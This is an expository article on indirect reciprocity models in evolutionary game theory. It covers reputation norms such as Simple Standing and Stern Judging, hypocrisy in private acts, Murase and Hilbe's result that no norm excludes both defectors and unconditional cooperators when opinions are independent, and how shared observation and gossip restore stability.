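The nine rules that support honesty combine Simple Standing, Stern Judging or Shunning for public acts with any of the same three for private acts. Image Scoring does not support honesty in either setting. Hypocrisy has 48 supporting rules, which combine one of those three for public acts with any of the 16 possible rules for private acts. Hypocrites cooperate less overall because none of them help in private.

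CCCD and CDCC cooperate unconditionally in only one kind of meeting. CCCD helps defectors in public, where observers use Image Scoring and would judge it bad for refusing, and refuses them in private, where observers excuse the refusal. These refusals keep defectors out if b/c is high enough. The threshold is higher than for honesty because a bad player still gets help in one kind of meeting, which makes a good reputation less valuable.

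Honesty and hypocrisy can both be stable under the same conditions. In the example with q = 0.3, helping in private costs 1 and brings back 1.38 among honest players. Among hypocrites it brings back only 0.69, because a good reputation brings help only in public. A population therefore keeps whichever of the two strategies it starts with.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked their analysis in simulations with b/c = 5, an assessment error of 0.03 and Simple Standing in both settings, and the results agreed. The analysis predicts that hypocrisy is stable but honesty is not when 80 per cent of meetings are public and observers see 10 per cent of private acts. It predicts the reverse when 10 per cent of meetings are public and observers see 80 per cent of private acts, and that both are stable when each figure is 25 per cent.

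Universal defection is stable for every p and q, and sometimes it is the only stable outcome. For example, when b/c = 1.5 and p = q = 0.4, private help among honest players returns only 0.94 per unit of cost, and so does public help among hypocrites. If b/c is above 2, universal defection is never the only stable outcome.

### Rare observation and recognizable privacy

In this kind of model, the fact that private acts are rarely seen is not enough by itself to favor hypocrisy. Kim and Murase consider public assessment in which observers see each act with the same probability, and a donor whose act goes unseen keeps its old reputation. If observers see one act in ten, each act is ten times less likely to affect the donor's reputation, but each reputation lasts ten times as long and is worth ten times as much. The conditions for stable cooperation therefore don't change. The formula for honesty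 leads to the same conclusion, because Q equals q when every meeting is private, and honesty then needs only b/c > 1.

Hypocrites must be able to tell private meetings from public ones, and they do better when private meetings are rare. If nine meetings in ten are public, a hypocrite caught refusing in private can soon repair its reputation in public, and honesty requires q above 0.31. A bad reputation lasts much longer if one meeting in ten is public, and q then need only be above 0.05. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore predict that people will help less in private when private acts are hard to observe and private meetings are unusual, and call for experiments to test this.

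Their condition is also easier to meet than the older q > c/b, which would require q to be above one third here. In the older model, observers always update a donor's reputation, but people who meet the donor later sometimes don't know that reputation. This ignorance makes a good reputation less valuable but doesn't make it last longer. Kim and Murase analyse a modern version, which they call reputation fading, and find the same threshold.

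Kim and Murase point out that the effects of rare observation and lasting reputations cancel out only if players stay in the game long enough. A bad player who is likely to leave before anyone sees it help has little reason to reform. The argument also requires everyone to share the same opinions. In *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (2013), individuals rely on what they observe directly and so can disagree, and a player may be able to refuse a recipient without harming its own reputation.

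### Compared with the unconditional cooperator

Observers can deter hypocrites by seeing more private acts, or by judging private refusals of good recipients more harshly. Neither change affects unconditional cooperators, because they never refuse anyone. Deterring them depends on how observers judge a donor who meets a bad recipient.

Unconditional cooperators can also help hypocrites invade. In the honest population with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, hypocrites earn less than the residents. But if some of the honest players become unconditional cooperators, they will help a hypocrite even when observers have caught it refusing. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 28 per cent of the population, hypocrites earn more than the residents. A player that never helps anyone can invade only when unconditional cooperators exceed two thirds.

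A player who cares only about its reputation need not follow any one of these action rules. It can work out the best act for each meeting, which depends on the assessment rule and the chance that someone is watching. The table shows what such a player does among honest residents when b = 3, c = 1, half of all meetings are public and nobody makes mistakes.

| Assessment rule, in public and in private | Observers see 10% of private acts | Observers see 30% of private acts |
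|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | helps everyone in public and nobody in private | helps everyone |
| Simple Standing or Stern Judging | helps the good in public and nobody in private | helps the good and refuses the bad everywhere |

If more than about 82 per cent of residents help regardless of reputation, every entry changes to "helps nobody", because a good reputation is then worth less than the cost of helping once.

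In the bottom right entry, the player acts exactly as a conditional cooperator does, so an observer who saw everything it did couldn't tell whether it cared about the recipient's record or only its own. Ohtsuki and colleagues acknowledge this "cynical interpretation" of their honest strategy, which is stable only when private help leaves the helper better off on average.

To act this way, however, the player must know which recipients its observers consider bad. Under public assessment everyone shares the same opinion, so the player can rely on its own. If opinions are statistically independent, it cannot infer the observers' opinions from its own, and Murase and Hilbe show that it then does best by treating good and bad recipients alike.

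## Why no norm excludes both kinds of free rider when opinions are independent

Suppose Alice can help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge Alice by what she does and by what he thinks of Bob, and he may later have to decide whether to help her. Under Simple Standing, he will think badly of her for refusing to help Bob if he considers Bob good, but not if he considers Bob bad. Alice would therefore like to know Charlie's opinion of Bob, but she knows only her own.

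Under public assessment, Alice can infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, because they share it. Under solitary observation, she can't. Only one person observes each act, so Alice and Charlie have judged Bob by different acts. If everyone follows the same norm, Bob also behaves no better or worse than anyone else, so nothing about him would lead them both to judge him more or less favorably than others. Their opinions are then independent, and Charlie is as likely to consider Bob good when Alice considers him bad as when she considers him good.

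Alice therefore has no reason to treat Bob differently from any other recipient. If helping improves her reputation enough to cover the cost, it does so whoever the recipient is, so she should help everyone. Otherwise she should help nobody. Murase and Hilbe formalized this argument in 2024, proving that under any second-order norm, a rare mutant can always get the highest possible payoff by helping everyone or by helping no one. No such norm can therefore keep out both defectors and unconditional cooperators.

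### How many players have a good reputation

The proof starts with a large population in which everyone follows the same norm. In each round, a random donor meets a random recipient, and one random observer updates its opinion of the donor. The donor helps with probability P(G) if it considers the recipient good and P(B) if it considers the recipient bad. A conditional cooperator has P(G) = 1 and P(B) = 0. As before, R(G,C) is the probability, errors included, that an observer judges a donor good for helping a good recipient, and R(G,D), R(B,C) and R(B,D) cover the other three cases. But the recipient is now good or bad in the observer's own opinion, which the donor may not share.

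Let h be the chance that a random player holds another to be good. A donor then helps with probability

p_r = hP(G) + (1 − h)P(B).

The observer considers the recipient good with probability h, whatever the donor thinks. Averaged over the observer's two possible opinions, a donor who helps gets a good reputation with probability

g_C = hR(G,C) + (1 − h)R(B,C),

and a donor who refuses gets one with probability

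g_D = hR(G,D) + (1 − h)R(B,D).

This step requires independent opinions. If donors and observers tended to agree, an observer who saw a donor refuse a bad recipient would usually think badly of that recipient too, and g_D would differ between justified and unjustified refusals.

The share of good opinions stops changing when

h = p_r g_C + (1 − p_r) g_D.

This equation is quadratic in h. As long as observers sometimes make mistakes, it has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and the population reaches it from any starting point.

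Take conditional cooperators who use Simple Standing, with an assessment error of μ = 0.02. Donors help with probability h. Observers always approve of help, apart from errors, so g_C = 0.98. They approve of a refusal only if they consider the recipient bad, so g_D = 0.02h + 0.98(1 − h), or 0.98 − 0.96h. The condition becomes

0.96h² − 1.96h + 0.98 = 0,

and its solution is h = 0.875.

One opinion in eight is therefore bad, compared with one in fifty under public assessment with the same norm and error rate. The observers' own mistakes explain only a small part of the increase. In about 11 per cent of meetings, the donor considers the recipient bad and refuses, while the observer considers the recipient good and blames the donor. Each of these disagreements usually gives another innocent player a bad reputation, which leads to more refusals and more disagreements.

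### Help given and help received

A single mutant now enters the population and helps residents with an average probability p. It may use any strategy, including one with its own way of judging people or a much longer memory than the residents have, but the residents respond only to its acts. Because the mutant's opinions are independent of theirs, those acts look to the residents like help given at random with probability p.

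The chance that a resident considers the mutant good is

H = p g_C + (1 − p) g_D.

Residents help the mutant with probability P(G) when they consider it good and P(B) when they consider it bad. Substituting H and collecting the terms gives

help received = pP_b + P_0,

where

P_b = [P(G) − P(B)](g_C − g_D)

P_0 = P(B) + [P(G) − P(B)]g_D.

P_0 is the help a mutant gets even if it never helps anyone. P_b is the reward for helping, measured in help received. It equals the advantage of being good times the amount by which helping raises the chance of being good. Neither quantity depends on the mutant, so the help it receives is a linear function of the help it gives.

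Murase and Hilbe checked this in simulations with 99 residents and one mutant. They used each of the four assessment rules compared earlier as the resident rule, with μ = 0.02. Some mutants helped at random at fixed rates between 0 and 100 per cent, and others followed their own second-order strategies. They let opinions settle for 100,000 rounds, then recorded the next million. For each resident rule, the results for all the mutants fell on the predicted line.

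The mutant's payoff is b times the help it receives minus c times the help it gives:

payoff = b(pP_b + P_0) − cp = (bP_b − c)p + bP_0.

This payoff is also a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end. If bP_b is greater than c, the payoff rises with p and the mutant does best by helping everyone. If bP_b is less than c, it does best by helping nobody. If bP_b equals c, p makes no difference.

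The residents are on the same line, at p = p_r. Errors keep h strictly between 0 and 1, so if residents treat good and bad recipients differently, p_r is also strictly between 0 and 1. Unless bP_b = c, the free riders at one end of the line then earn more than the residents, and those at the other end earn less.

If the residents ignore reputations, then P(G) = P(B), and P_b is zero because a good reputation brings no extra help. Defectors then do best, so they invade if the residents help anyone at all. Universal defection is the only resident behavior that earns more than every mutant that behaves differently.

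### How two conditions become one

Under public assessment, conditional cooperation is stable if the reward for helping a good recipient is greater than c and the reward for helping a bad one is less than c. Under solitary observation, the reward for conditional cooperators is

bP_b = h × b[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] + (1 − h) × b[R(B,C) − R(B,D)].

The two terms in square brackets, multiplied by b, are the two rewards from public assessment. Alice still earns one reward if Charlie considers Bob good and the other if Charlie considers Bob bad, but she can't tell which case she is in. She can only compare the average reward with the cost c, and because that average is the same for every recipient, it can't be above c for some and below it for others.

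With b = 3 and c = 1, the two rewards under Simple Standing are 2.88 and 0. Their average, weighted by h = 0.875, is 2.52. Helping costs Alice 1 and earns her 2.52 on average, whether she considers Bob good or bad.

Justified defection still exists under this norm, because observers excuse donors who refuse a recipient the observers consider bad. But donors can't take advantage of it, since an observer excuses 14 per cent of Alice's refusals whether she considers the recipient good or bad.

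### A worked example

When the residents are conditional cooperators who use Simple Standing with μ = 0.02, P_0 is 0.14 and P_b is 0.98 − 0.14 = 0.84. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who cooperates with probability p earns 1.52p + 0.42. The residents have p = 0.875 and earn 1.75, while unconditional cooperators earn 1.94 and defectors earn 0.42.

An unconditional cooperator helps in the 12.5 per cent of meetings in which a resident would refuse, which lowers its payoff by 0.125. Observers consider it good 98 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for a resident, so it receives help 10.5 percentage points more often. Each act of help is worth 3, so this raises its payoff by 0.315, for a net advantage of 0.19. It gets better treatment than residents because observers blame them for refusals that they think are justified.

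If b falls to 1.1, helping returns only 0.92 per unit of cost, so the payoff becomes 0.154 − 0.076p and the order reverses. Defectors earn 0.154, residents 0.0875 and unconditional cooperators 0.078.

The result also applies to mutants that judge differently from the residents. Such a mutant's private opinions matter here, unlike under public assessment, because they affect how often it helps and therefore its position on the line. The table shows the residents, the two kinds of free rider, and three conditional cooperators that use a different assessment rule from the residents.

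| Player among Simple Standing residents | How often it helps | How often it receives help | Payoff if b = 3 | Payoff if b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 98% | 1.94 | 0.078 |
| Resident | 87.5% | 87.5% | 1.75 | 0.088 |
| Mutant using Image Scoring | 86% | 86.2% | 1.73 | 0.089 |
| Mutant using Stern Judging | 50% | 56% | 1.18 | 0.116 |
| Mutant using Shunning | 12.5% | 24.5% | 0.61 | 0.145 |
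| Defector | 0% | 14% | 0.42 | 0.154 |

The mutants that judge more harshly help less often, so they do worse when b = 3 and better when b = 1.1, whether or not their judgements are sensible.

Alice could do better than all of them if she knew Charlie's opinion. She would help Bob when Charlie considered him good and refuse otherwise. Charlie would then consider her good 98 per cent of the time, and she would help in only 87.5 per cent of meetings. With b = 3 she would earn 2.065, compared with 1.94 for helping everyone.

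### Four norms that fail in different ways

The residents keep defectors out only if b/c is greater than 1/P_b. The table gives this threshold for conditional cooperators under each of the four assessment rules, again with μ = 0.02.

| Assessment rule | Players considered good (h) | Chance of a good reputation after helping | Chance of a good reputation after refusing | P_b | Defectors stay out if b/c is above |
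|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 50% | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Simple Standing | 87.5% | 98% | 14% | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Shunning | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0.02 | 51 |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | no value |

Above the threshold, unconditional cooperators earn more than the residents, and below it defectors do.

Image Scoring gives the largest reward for helping because observers ignore the recipient's reputation, so their disagreements about it don't matter. But ignoring the recipient's reputation is also why Image Scoring fails to exclude unconditional cooperators, as it does under public assessment.

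Under Shunning, a donor gets a good reputation only by helping a recipient whom the observer considers good. A resident donor helps only if it also considers the recipient good. When opinions are independent, both consider the recipient good with probability h². If half the population is good, this happens in only a quarter of meetings, and good reputations soon become rare. Public assessment doesn't have this problem because the donor and the observer always agree.

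Stern Judging does worst. Its two rewards under public assessment are 2.88 and −2.88. Half of all opinions are good, so these rewards average to zero under solitary observation. Observers are as likely to praise a donor for refusing as for helping, and reputations carry no information about how players behave. The residents help each other half the time and earn 1. A defector receives help just as often but never gives any, so it earns 1.5, and increasing b doesn't remove its advantage.

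Making errors rarer doesn't make Simple Standing stable either. For this norm, the reward simplifies to

P_b = 1 − μ − √(μ(1 − μ)).

At μ = 0.001, P_b is 0.967 and 96.9 per cent of opinions are good. With b = 3, an unconditional cooperator has a payoff of 1.997 and a resident 1.939, so the cooperator's advantage has shrunk from 0.19 to 0.06. When μ is above about 0.24, the reward is so low that helping is no longer worthwhile, and defectors invade instead.

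### The exception

If bP_b equals c, the payoff line is flat and neither kind of free rider has an advantage. Generous Scoring, under which observers forgive some refusals at random, is designed to meet this condition. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues developed it in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* as a counterpart to Generous Tit-for-Tat, a repeated-game strategy in which a player returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

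In a large population, the required probability of forgiveness is

1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b],

which is 0.653 with b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02. After errors, a donor who helps gets a good reputation 98 per cent of the time and a donor who refuses gets one 64.7 per cent of the time. The difference is one third. Helping therefore brings back 3 × 1/3 = 1, exactly what it costs. Among conditional cooperators 97 per cent of opinions are good, and the residents, unconditional cooperators and defectors all earn 1.94.

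Observers who use this norm don't consider the recipient, so it works the same way whether or not they agree with the donor. Schmid and colleagues studied a different setting, in which everyone observes every interaction but outside observers sometimes misread what happened. They proved that Generous Scoring is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching to another strategy, however complex. In a group of 50 with the same benefit, cost and error rate, cooperation is possible if two players who have just met have at least about a 1 per cent chance of meeting again. Generous Tit-for-Tat, which relies on players' own experience of each other, needs a chance of at least one third.

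But a Nash equilibrium need not be evolutionarily stable, and Generous Scoring remains open to neutral invasion. Small changes in b also break the equality. If observers keep forgiving 65.3 per cent of refusals and b rises from 3 to 3.3, helping returns 1.1 and unconditional cooperators spread, while if b falls to 2.7, helping returns 0.9 and defectors spread.

Schmid and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that players don't have to calculate the right probability. In their simulations, players tried strategies at random and tended to copy those that earned more. When new strategies were rare, populations tended to settle either on something close to universal defection or on conditional cooperation with some forgiveness. Cooperation based on indirect reciprocity declined quickly once more than about one new strategy appeared per generation.

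Other norms can meet the same condition. Glynatsi and colleagues describe a family of "equalizer" norms, under which every way of acting earns the same when assessment is public. One of these, Cautious Scoring, assesses helping or refusing a good recipient as Generous Scoring does. But with these numbers, observers approve of helping a bad recipient only about 35 per cent of the time and, apart from errors, never approve of refusing one. Both rewards then equal 1, as does any average of them, so the norm also makes mutants neutral under solitary observation. However, only half the players have a good reputation, and everyone earns 1 rather than 1.94.

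Even Simple Standing meets the condition if b is exactly 1.19 times c. In that case, too, neither defectors nor unconditional cooperators are at a disadvantage.

### Mutants that help at random

A mutant that ignores reputations and helps at random, as often as the residents do on average, earns as much as the residents whatever the values of b and c.

Among the Simple Standing residents, this random cooperator would help 87.5 per cent of the time. It has the same p as the residents, so it is at the same point on the payoff line and earns the same 1.75. It refuses some good recipients and helps some bad ones, which a resident would never do knowingly. Observers can't tell the difference, because a resident's refusals are also unrelated to the observer's own opinion of the recipient.

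Murase and Hilbe show that residents and random cooperators still have equal payoffs however common the random cooperators become. Replacing a resident with a random cooperator doesn't change how often anyone helps or how anyone judges the others, as long as the newcomer judges by the same rule. In simulations with 100 players, payoffs were equal at every mixture of random cooperators and residents using Simple Standing. Selection therefore doesn't stop random cooperators from spreading by chance.

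As random cooperators spread, defectors receive more help, because random cooperators don't withhold it from players with bad reputations. Suppose a share y of the population are conditional cooperators, with b = 3. A defector receives help 14 per cent of the time from them but 87.5 per cent of the time from the random cooperators. Its payoff is 3[0.14y + 0.875(1 − y)], which exceeds 1.75 once y falls below about 0.40. Above this level, the population is still open to unconditional cooperators, so chance can lower y until defectors can invade.

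Random cooperators do not pose the same threat when everyone watches the same acts. In another set of simulations, all the other players observed each donor, and the Simple Standing residents helped each other 96 per cent of the time. Random cooperators who helped at the same rate earned less than the residents. Observers often agreed with a resident about who deserved to be refused, so they excused its refusals more often than a random cooperator's.

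### More than two reputations

Murase and Hilbe extended the proof to any number of reputation levels. No norm excludes both kinds of free rider even if, for example, players rate one another from 1 to 10 and help those with higher ratings more often.

With M levels, the shares h₁ to h_M describe the residents' opinions, and the chance of helping a recipient at each level describes their action rule. The assessment rule gives the probability that a donor moves to each level after helping or refusing, depending on the observer's rating of the recipient. A mutant's rating of Bob is still independent of Charlie's, so, averaged over Charlie's possible ratings, helping gives the mutant one fixed distribution of ratings and refusing gives another. Each distribution gives a certain chance of receiving help later, and the difference between the two chances replaces P_b. Help received is again a linear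 function of help given, so the mutant does best by either always helping or never helping.

To check this, Murase and Hilbe simulated two norms under which a player can be good, neutral or bad, again with 100 players and μ = 0.02. Under both norms, donors help only good recipients, and observers approve of any act towards a neutral recipient. Under the first norm, a donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes neutral, and one who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Under the second, the donor who refuses becomes good, and the one who helps becomes neutral. Both norms support stable cooperation under public assessment, but both produced straight lines under solitary observation.

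Murase and Hilbe apply the random-cooperator argument to other complicated norms, including third-order norms and norms under which an interaction also changes the recipient's reputation. The argument requires only that observers can't distinguish a resident's refusals from random ones, so it holds even when the payoff isn't linear. Murase and Hilbe conclude that a more elaborate norm cannot make cooperation evolutionarily stable as long as opinions remain independent.

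### Where the proof stops

The impossibility result applies to a population with one resident norm and at most one other strategy. It shows that no norm that everyone follows can resist every mutant, but it doesn't rule out cooperation.

Unconditional cooperators can invade Simple Standing residents, but they don't replace them entirely. The invaders help more often than the residents they replace, so cooperation increases at first. Their spread also makes a good reputation less valuable, as it does under Image Scoring. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations, conditional cooperators began to earn more than unconditional cooperators once the unconditional type was common enough, and the two types could coexist. Earlier work suggests that such a mixture can also keep out defectors, but Murase and Hilbe leave open whether it can resist a wider range of mutants, including random cooperators. They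 also note that other mechanisms, such as dividing the population into groups, might support cooperation even when opinions are independent.

A more basic reason why the proof doesn't carry over directly to mixed populations is that solitary observation makes opinions independent only if there are no lasting differences between the players being judged. Suppose one player in ten is a defector and the rest are conditional cooperators who use Simple Standing, with μ = 0.02 as before. The conditional cooperators then consider about 86 per cent of their own kind good, but only 22 per cent of the defectors. The chance that Charlie considers Bob good is 84 per cent if Alice considers Bob good, but 61 per cent if she considers him bad, because he is then more likely than average to be a defector.

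Alice's opinion of Bob now helps her predict the return from helping him, although she and Charlie have never seen the same act or spoken to each other. With b = 3, helping Bob brings back 2.18 on average if she considers him good and 1.59 if she considers him bad. Both exceed the cost of 1, so she does best to help everyone. But if helping cost 2, she would do best to help only the recipients she considers good.

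## How shared opinions make it possible to exclude both

When opinions are independent, Alice cannot use her opinion of Bob to predict Charlie's. If she and Charlie have seen the same acts or talked to each other, she can predict it to some extent, and she may then earn more by treating good and bad recipients differently.

Murase and Hilbe use h_G, the chance that Charlie considers Bob good given that Alice does, to measure how well Alice's opinion of Bob predicts Charlie's. If opinions are independent, h_G equals h, the chance that a random player considers Bob good. Under public assessment, h_G is 1.

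Alice also needs to know how likely Charlie is to consider Bob good when she considers him bad. Call this chance h_B. Alice and Charlie are both randomly chosen, so it is just as common for only Alice to consider Bob good as for only Charlie to do so. The probabilities of these two cases are h(1 − h_G) and (1 − h)h_B, and setting them equal gives

h_B = h(1 − h_G)/(1 − h).

If 90 per cent of opinions are good and h_G is 0.95, then h_B is 0.45. Alice and Charlie agree about 91 per cent of the players they judge, but Charlie disagrees with nearly half of Alice's bad opinions. Bad opinions are rare in a cooperative population, so mistakes make up a large share of them.

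### What Alice gains by helping

Suppose the residents are conditional cooperators who all use the same assessment rule. Let Δ_G = R(G,C) − R(G,D) be the amount by which helping raises Alice's chance of a good reputation if the observer considers the recipient good, and let Δ_B = R(B,C) − R(B,D) be the corresponding amount if the observer considers the recipient bad. Under public assessment, the reward for helping is then bΔ_G if the recipient is considered good and bΔ_B if the recipient is considered bad.

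When Alice considers Bob good, Charlie agrees with probability h_G. Helping then brings back bΔ_G with probability h_G and bΔ_B otherwise, and costs c. Alice considers the recipient good in a share h of her turns as donor, so over all her turns the average gain from helping good recipients is

α_G = h[h_G bΔ_G + (1 − h_G)bΔ_B − c].

By the same reasoning, the average gain from helping recipients she considers bad is

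α_B = (1 − h)[h_B bΔ_G + (1 − h_B)bΔ_B − c].

Now take a mutant who judges as the residents do but acts differently, helping good recipients with probability P′(G) and bad ones with probability P′(B). Its payoff is

α_G P′(G) + α_B P′(B) + K,

where K is what a defector earns. A conditional cooperator therefore earns α_G more than a defector, and an unconditional cooperator earns α_B more than a conditional one. Conditional cooperation is the single best way to act if α_G is positive and α_B is negative. If both are positive, Alice should help everyone, and if both are negative, she should help nobody.

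When opinions are independent, h_G and h_B both equal h. The two brackets are then identical, so α_G and α_B have the same sign, and one kind of free rider always does at least as well as the residents. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0, so the brackets become bΔ_G − c and bΔ_B − c. Requiring the first to be positive and the second negative gives the two known conditions, bΔ_G > c and bΔ_B < c.

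Between these extremes, the brackets differ by

(h_G − h_B) × b(Δ_G − Δ_B).

Excluding both kinds of free rider therefore requires some agreement between players and a norm that rewards helping a good recipient more than helping a bad one. Image Scoring rewards the two equally, so it cannot exclude both kinds of free rider however well players agree. More generally, each bracket contains a weighted average of the two rewards, so a norm that fails to exclude both kinds under public assessment also fails when players agree less.

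### Simple Standing needs a benefit that is neither too low nor too high

Under Simple Standing, Δ_G is 1 − 2μ and Δ_B is 0. Helping improves Alice's reputation only if the observer considers the recipient good. The condition α_G > 0 becomes

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)h_G],

which keeps defectors out, and α_B < 0 becomes

b/c < 1/[(1 − 2μ)h_B],

which keeps unconditional cooperators out.

For a given norm, h_G also determines h. Under Simple Standing,

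h = (1 − μ)/[2(1 − μ) − (1 − 2μ)h_G].

With μ = 0.02 and h_G = 0.98, h is 0.96 and h_B is 0.5. Conditional cooperators are then stable if b/c is between about 1.06 and 2.08. The running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, is above this range. The table shows payoffs for b/c below, inside and above the range, with c = 1. The random cooperator helps as often as the residents do but ignores reputations.

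| Player among Simple Standing residents | b = 1.05 | b = 1.5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.048 | 0.481 | 1.923 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.029 | 0.470 | 1.940 |
| Random cooperator | 0.030 | 0.455 | 1.872 |
| Defector | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.171 |

A higher benefit can make cooperation less stable, because a good reputation becomes too valuable to risk by punishing someone whom others may consider good. Suppose Alice considers Bob bad. If she refuses to help him, she saves 1, but half the time Charlie considers Bob good and blames her. Her chance of a good reputation is therefore 0.48 lower than if she had helped. If the benefit b is 1.5, she loses 0.72 as a result, which is less than the 1 she saves, so she does better to refuse. If b is 3, she loses 1.44 and does better to help.

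Under public assessment, Charlie never disagrees and there is no upper limit. When opinions are independent, the lower and upper limits are both 1.19 at this error rate, so the window is a single point. Conditional cooperators are stable at b = 3 only if h_G is above about 0.989.

Murase and Hilbe compare their result with Dalkiran and colleagues' earlier model of punishment. In that model, group members can punish an offence only if it is close to common knowledge. Otherwise, any one person would lose too much by punishing.

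### Stern Judging needs only a high enough benefit

Stern Judging also has Δ_G = 1 − 2μ, but its Δ_B is −(1 − 2μ), because helping a bad recipient damages the donor's reputation. The condition for keeping defectors out is

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(2h_G − 1)].

This condition is harder to meet than the one for Simple Standing, because each disagreement now counts against a helper instead of failing to reward them. At μ = 0.02 and h_G = 0.98, b/c must be above 1.09. At μ = 0.02 and b/c = 3, h_G must be above 0.674.

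The condition for keeping unconditional cooperators out is

(1 − 2μ)(2h_B − 1)b < c.

Under Stern Judging, h_B is never more than one half, so when Alice considers Bob bad, Charlie is at least as likely to agree as to disagree. Helping Bob therefore doesn't improve her reputation on average, and she has no reason to help him. The condition always holds, whatever the benefit.

At h_G = 0.98, for example, when Alice considers Bob bad, Charlie considers him good about a third of the time. If Alice helps Bob, her chance of a good reputation falls by 0.32. With b = 3, she loses 0.95 as a result, in addition to the cost of 1 for helping. Under Simple Standing with the same h_G, helping Bob would leave her 0.44 better off.

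But two groups that differ only in their norm won't usually have the same h_G, because how much people agree depends not only on what they see and hear but also on whether their norm resolves disagreements or spreads them.

### Watching the same acts

The most obvious reason people agree is that they see the same things. In models of simultaneous observation, everyone watches each donor, but observers make mistakes independently, so they can still disagree.

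Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, measured how much players disagree by calculating the distribution of goodness, the share of the population that considers a given player good. The average goodness is h. The chance that two random players both consider a third good is the square of the third player's goodness. The chance that one does given that the other does, h_G, is therefore the average of these squares divided by h. It ranges from h, when all players have the same goodness and opinions are independent, to 1, when everyone's goodness is either 0 or 1 and so players agree about everyone.

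Under Simple Standing with rare mistakes, most players have a goodness close to 1 and a few are close to 0. At μ = 0.02, about 96 per cent of players have a goodness of 0.98, 2 per cent have 0.94 and 2 per cent have 0.04. This gives an h_G of 0.978.

The distribution also explains the upper limit. About 4 per cent of all opinions are bad. Half of these are isolated mistakes about players whom nearly everyone else considers good. The other half concern the 2 per cent of players whom nearly everyone considers bad. Most of these players made such a mistake themselves and refused to help a good recipient, so almost all the observers blamed them.

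Both kinds of bad opinion become rarer as mistakes do, but they stay equally common. When Alice considers Bob bad, there is therefore a 50% chance that Charlie considers him good, however small μ is. If she refuses Bob, she loses b/2 on average and saves c, so she should refuse only if b/c is below 2.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) proved in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* that as assessment errors become very rare, Simple Standing resists both unconditional cooperators and defectors if and only if b/c is between 1 and 2. Their proof assumes donors always act as they intend. Murase and Hilbe get the same bounds on b/c from h and h_G alone.

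Stern Judging fails here, although everyone watches every act. Suppose Alice helps Bob, whom Charlie considers good and Dana considers bad. Under Simple Standing, Charlie and Dana both approve of Alice, so their disagreement about Bob doesn't spread to her. Under Stern Judging, Charlie approves and Dana doesn't, so they now disagree about Alice too. They would also disagree about her if she had refused. Mistakes keep adding disagreements and nothing removes them, until every player has a goodness of one half. Then h_G and h are both 0.5, and defectors invade at any benefit, as they do under solitary observation.

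Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, used a different method to reach the same conclusion about the two norms. They conclude that moderate simplicity is the key to cooperation when opinions are private. Their result conflicts with simulations that Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues published in 2018, in which neither norm sustained cooperation under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflict to the studies measuring different things. They tested whether a rare mutant earns more than the residents, while the simulations measured how often a mutant takes over a finite population, which also depends on chance.

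### Gossip

People can also come to agree by talking. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (2024), Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin model players who alternate between private observation and gossip. In each round every player is a donor to every other player, and everyone judges each of the others by one randomly chosen act. The players then gossip, and in each exchange one player adopts another's opinion of a third.

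The gossip duration, τ, is the amount of gossip between rounds of observation. In a group of N players, gossip replaces each opinion about τN/2 times between rounds, or about ten times when τ = 0.2 and N = 100.

Gossip doesn't change the average opinion, but it makes opinions more alike. If Alice and Charlie each trace their opinion of Bob back through the people they got it from, the two chains lead to the same original observer with probability 1 − e^(−τ), and then they agree. Otherwise their opinions are independent, and Charlie considers Bob bad with probability 1 − h. So

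1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

At τ = 0, this is solitary observation. As τ grows, the model approaches public assessment.

This and the formula linking h to h_G for each norm determine both quantities. The table shows the results for the two norms when μ = 0.02.

| Gossip duration τ | Good opinions, Stern Judging | Stern Judging is stable if b/c is | Good opinions, Simple Standing | Simple Standing is stable if b/c is |
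|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no value | 87.5% | no value |
| 0.3 | 66% | above 2.09 | 94% | between 1.09 and 1.50 |
| 1 | 94% | above 1.09 | 97% | between 1.05 and 2.92 |
| 3 | 98% | above 1.04 | 98% | between 1.04 and 21 |

Kawakatsu and colleagues worked out the critical gossip duration above which a population using Stern Judging is stable. Writing β for b/c, it is

τ* = ln{[2 − β/(β − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] × [β/(β − 1/(1 − 2μ))]},

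provided that b/c is above 1/(1 − 2μ), the threshold under public assessment. With b/c = 3 and μ = 0.02, τ* is about 0.2. At that point only about 18 per cent of pairs of opinions come from the same observer, so a norm that collapses completely under private observation needs surprisingly little gossip to become stable. The critical duration is longer when the benefit is smaller. It is 0.32 at b/c = 2 and 0.46 at b/c = 1.5.

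Kawakatsu and colleagues considered only unconditional cooperators and defectors as competitors. Murase and Hilbe derived the same critical duration from α_G and α_B, and their derivation covers mutants with any action rule, including those that act partly at random.

With b/c = 3, Simple Standing excludes unconditional cooperators only if the gossip duration τ is above about 1.03, five times the critical duration for Stern Judging. But Stern Judging can be stable without producing a high level of cooperation. Just above τ = 0.2, only about 60 per cent of opinions under Stern Judging are good, and residents earn 1.2. With the same amount of gossip, residents using Simple Standing earn about 1.85, but unconditional cooperators can invade them.

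The number of exchanges needed also grows with the size of the group. To reach τ = 0.2, players must replace each opinion about ten times in a group of 100 and about a hundred times in a group of 1,000. Murase and Hilbe suggest more generally that people in small groups align their opinions more easily, which may limit the size of groups that can sustain cooperation in this way.

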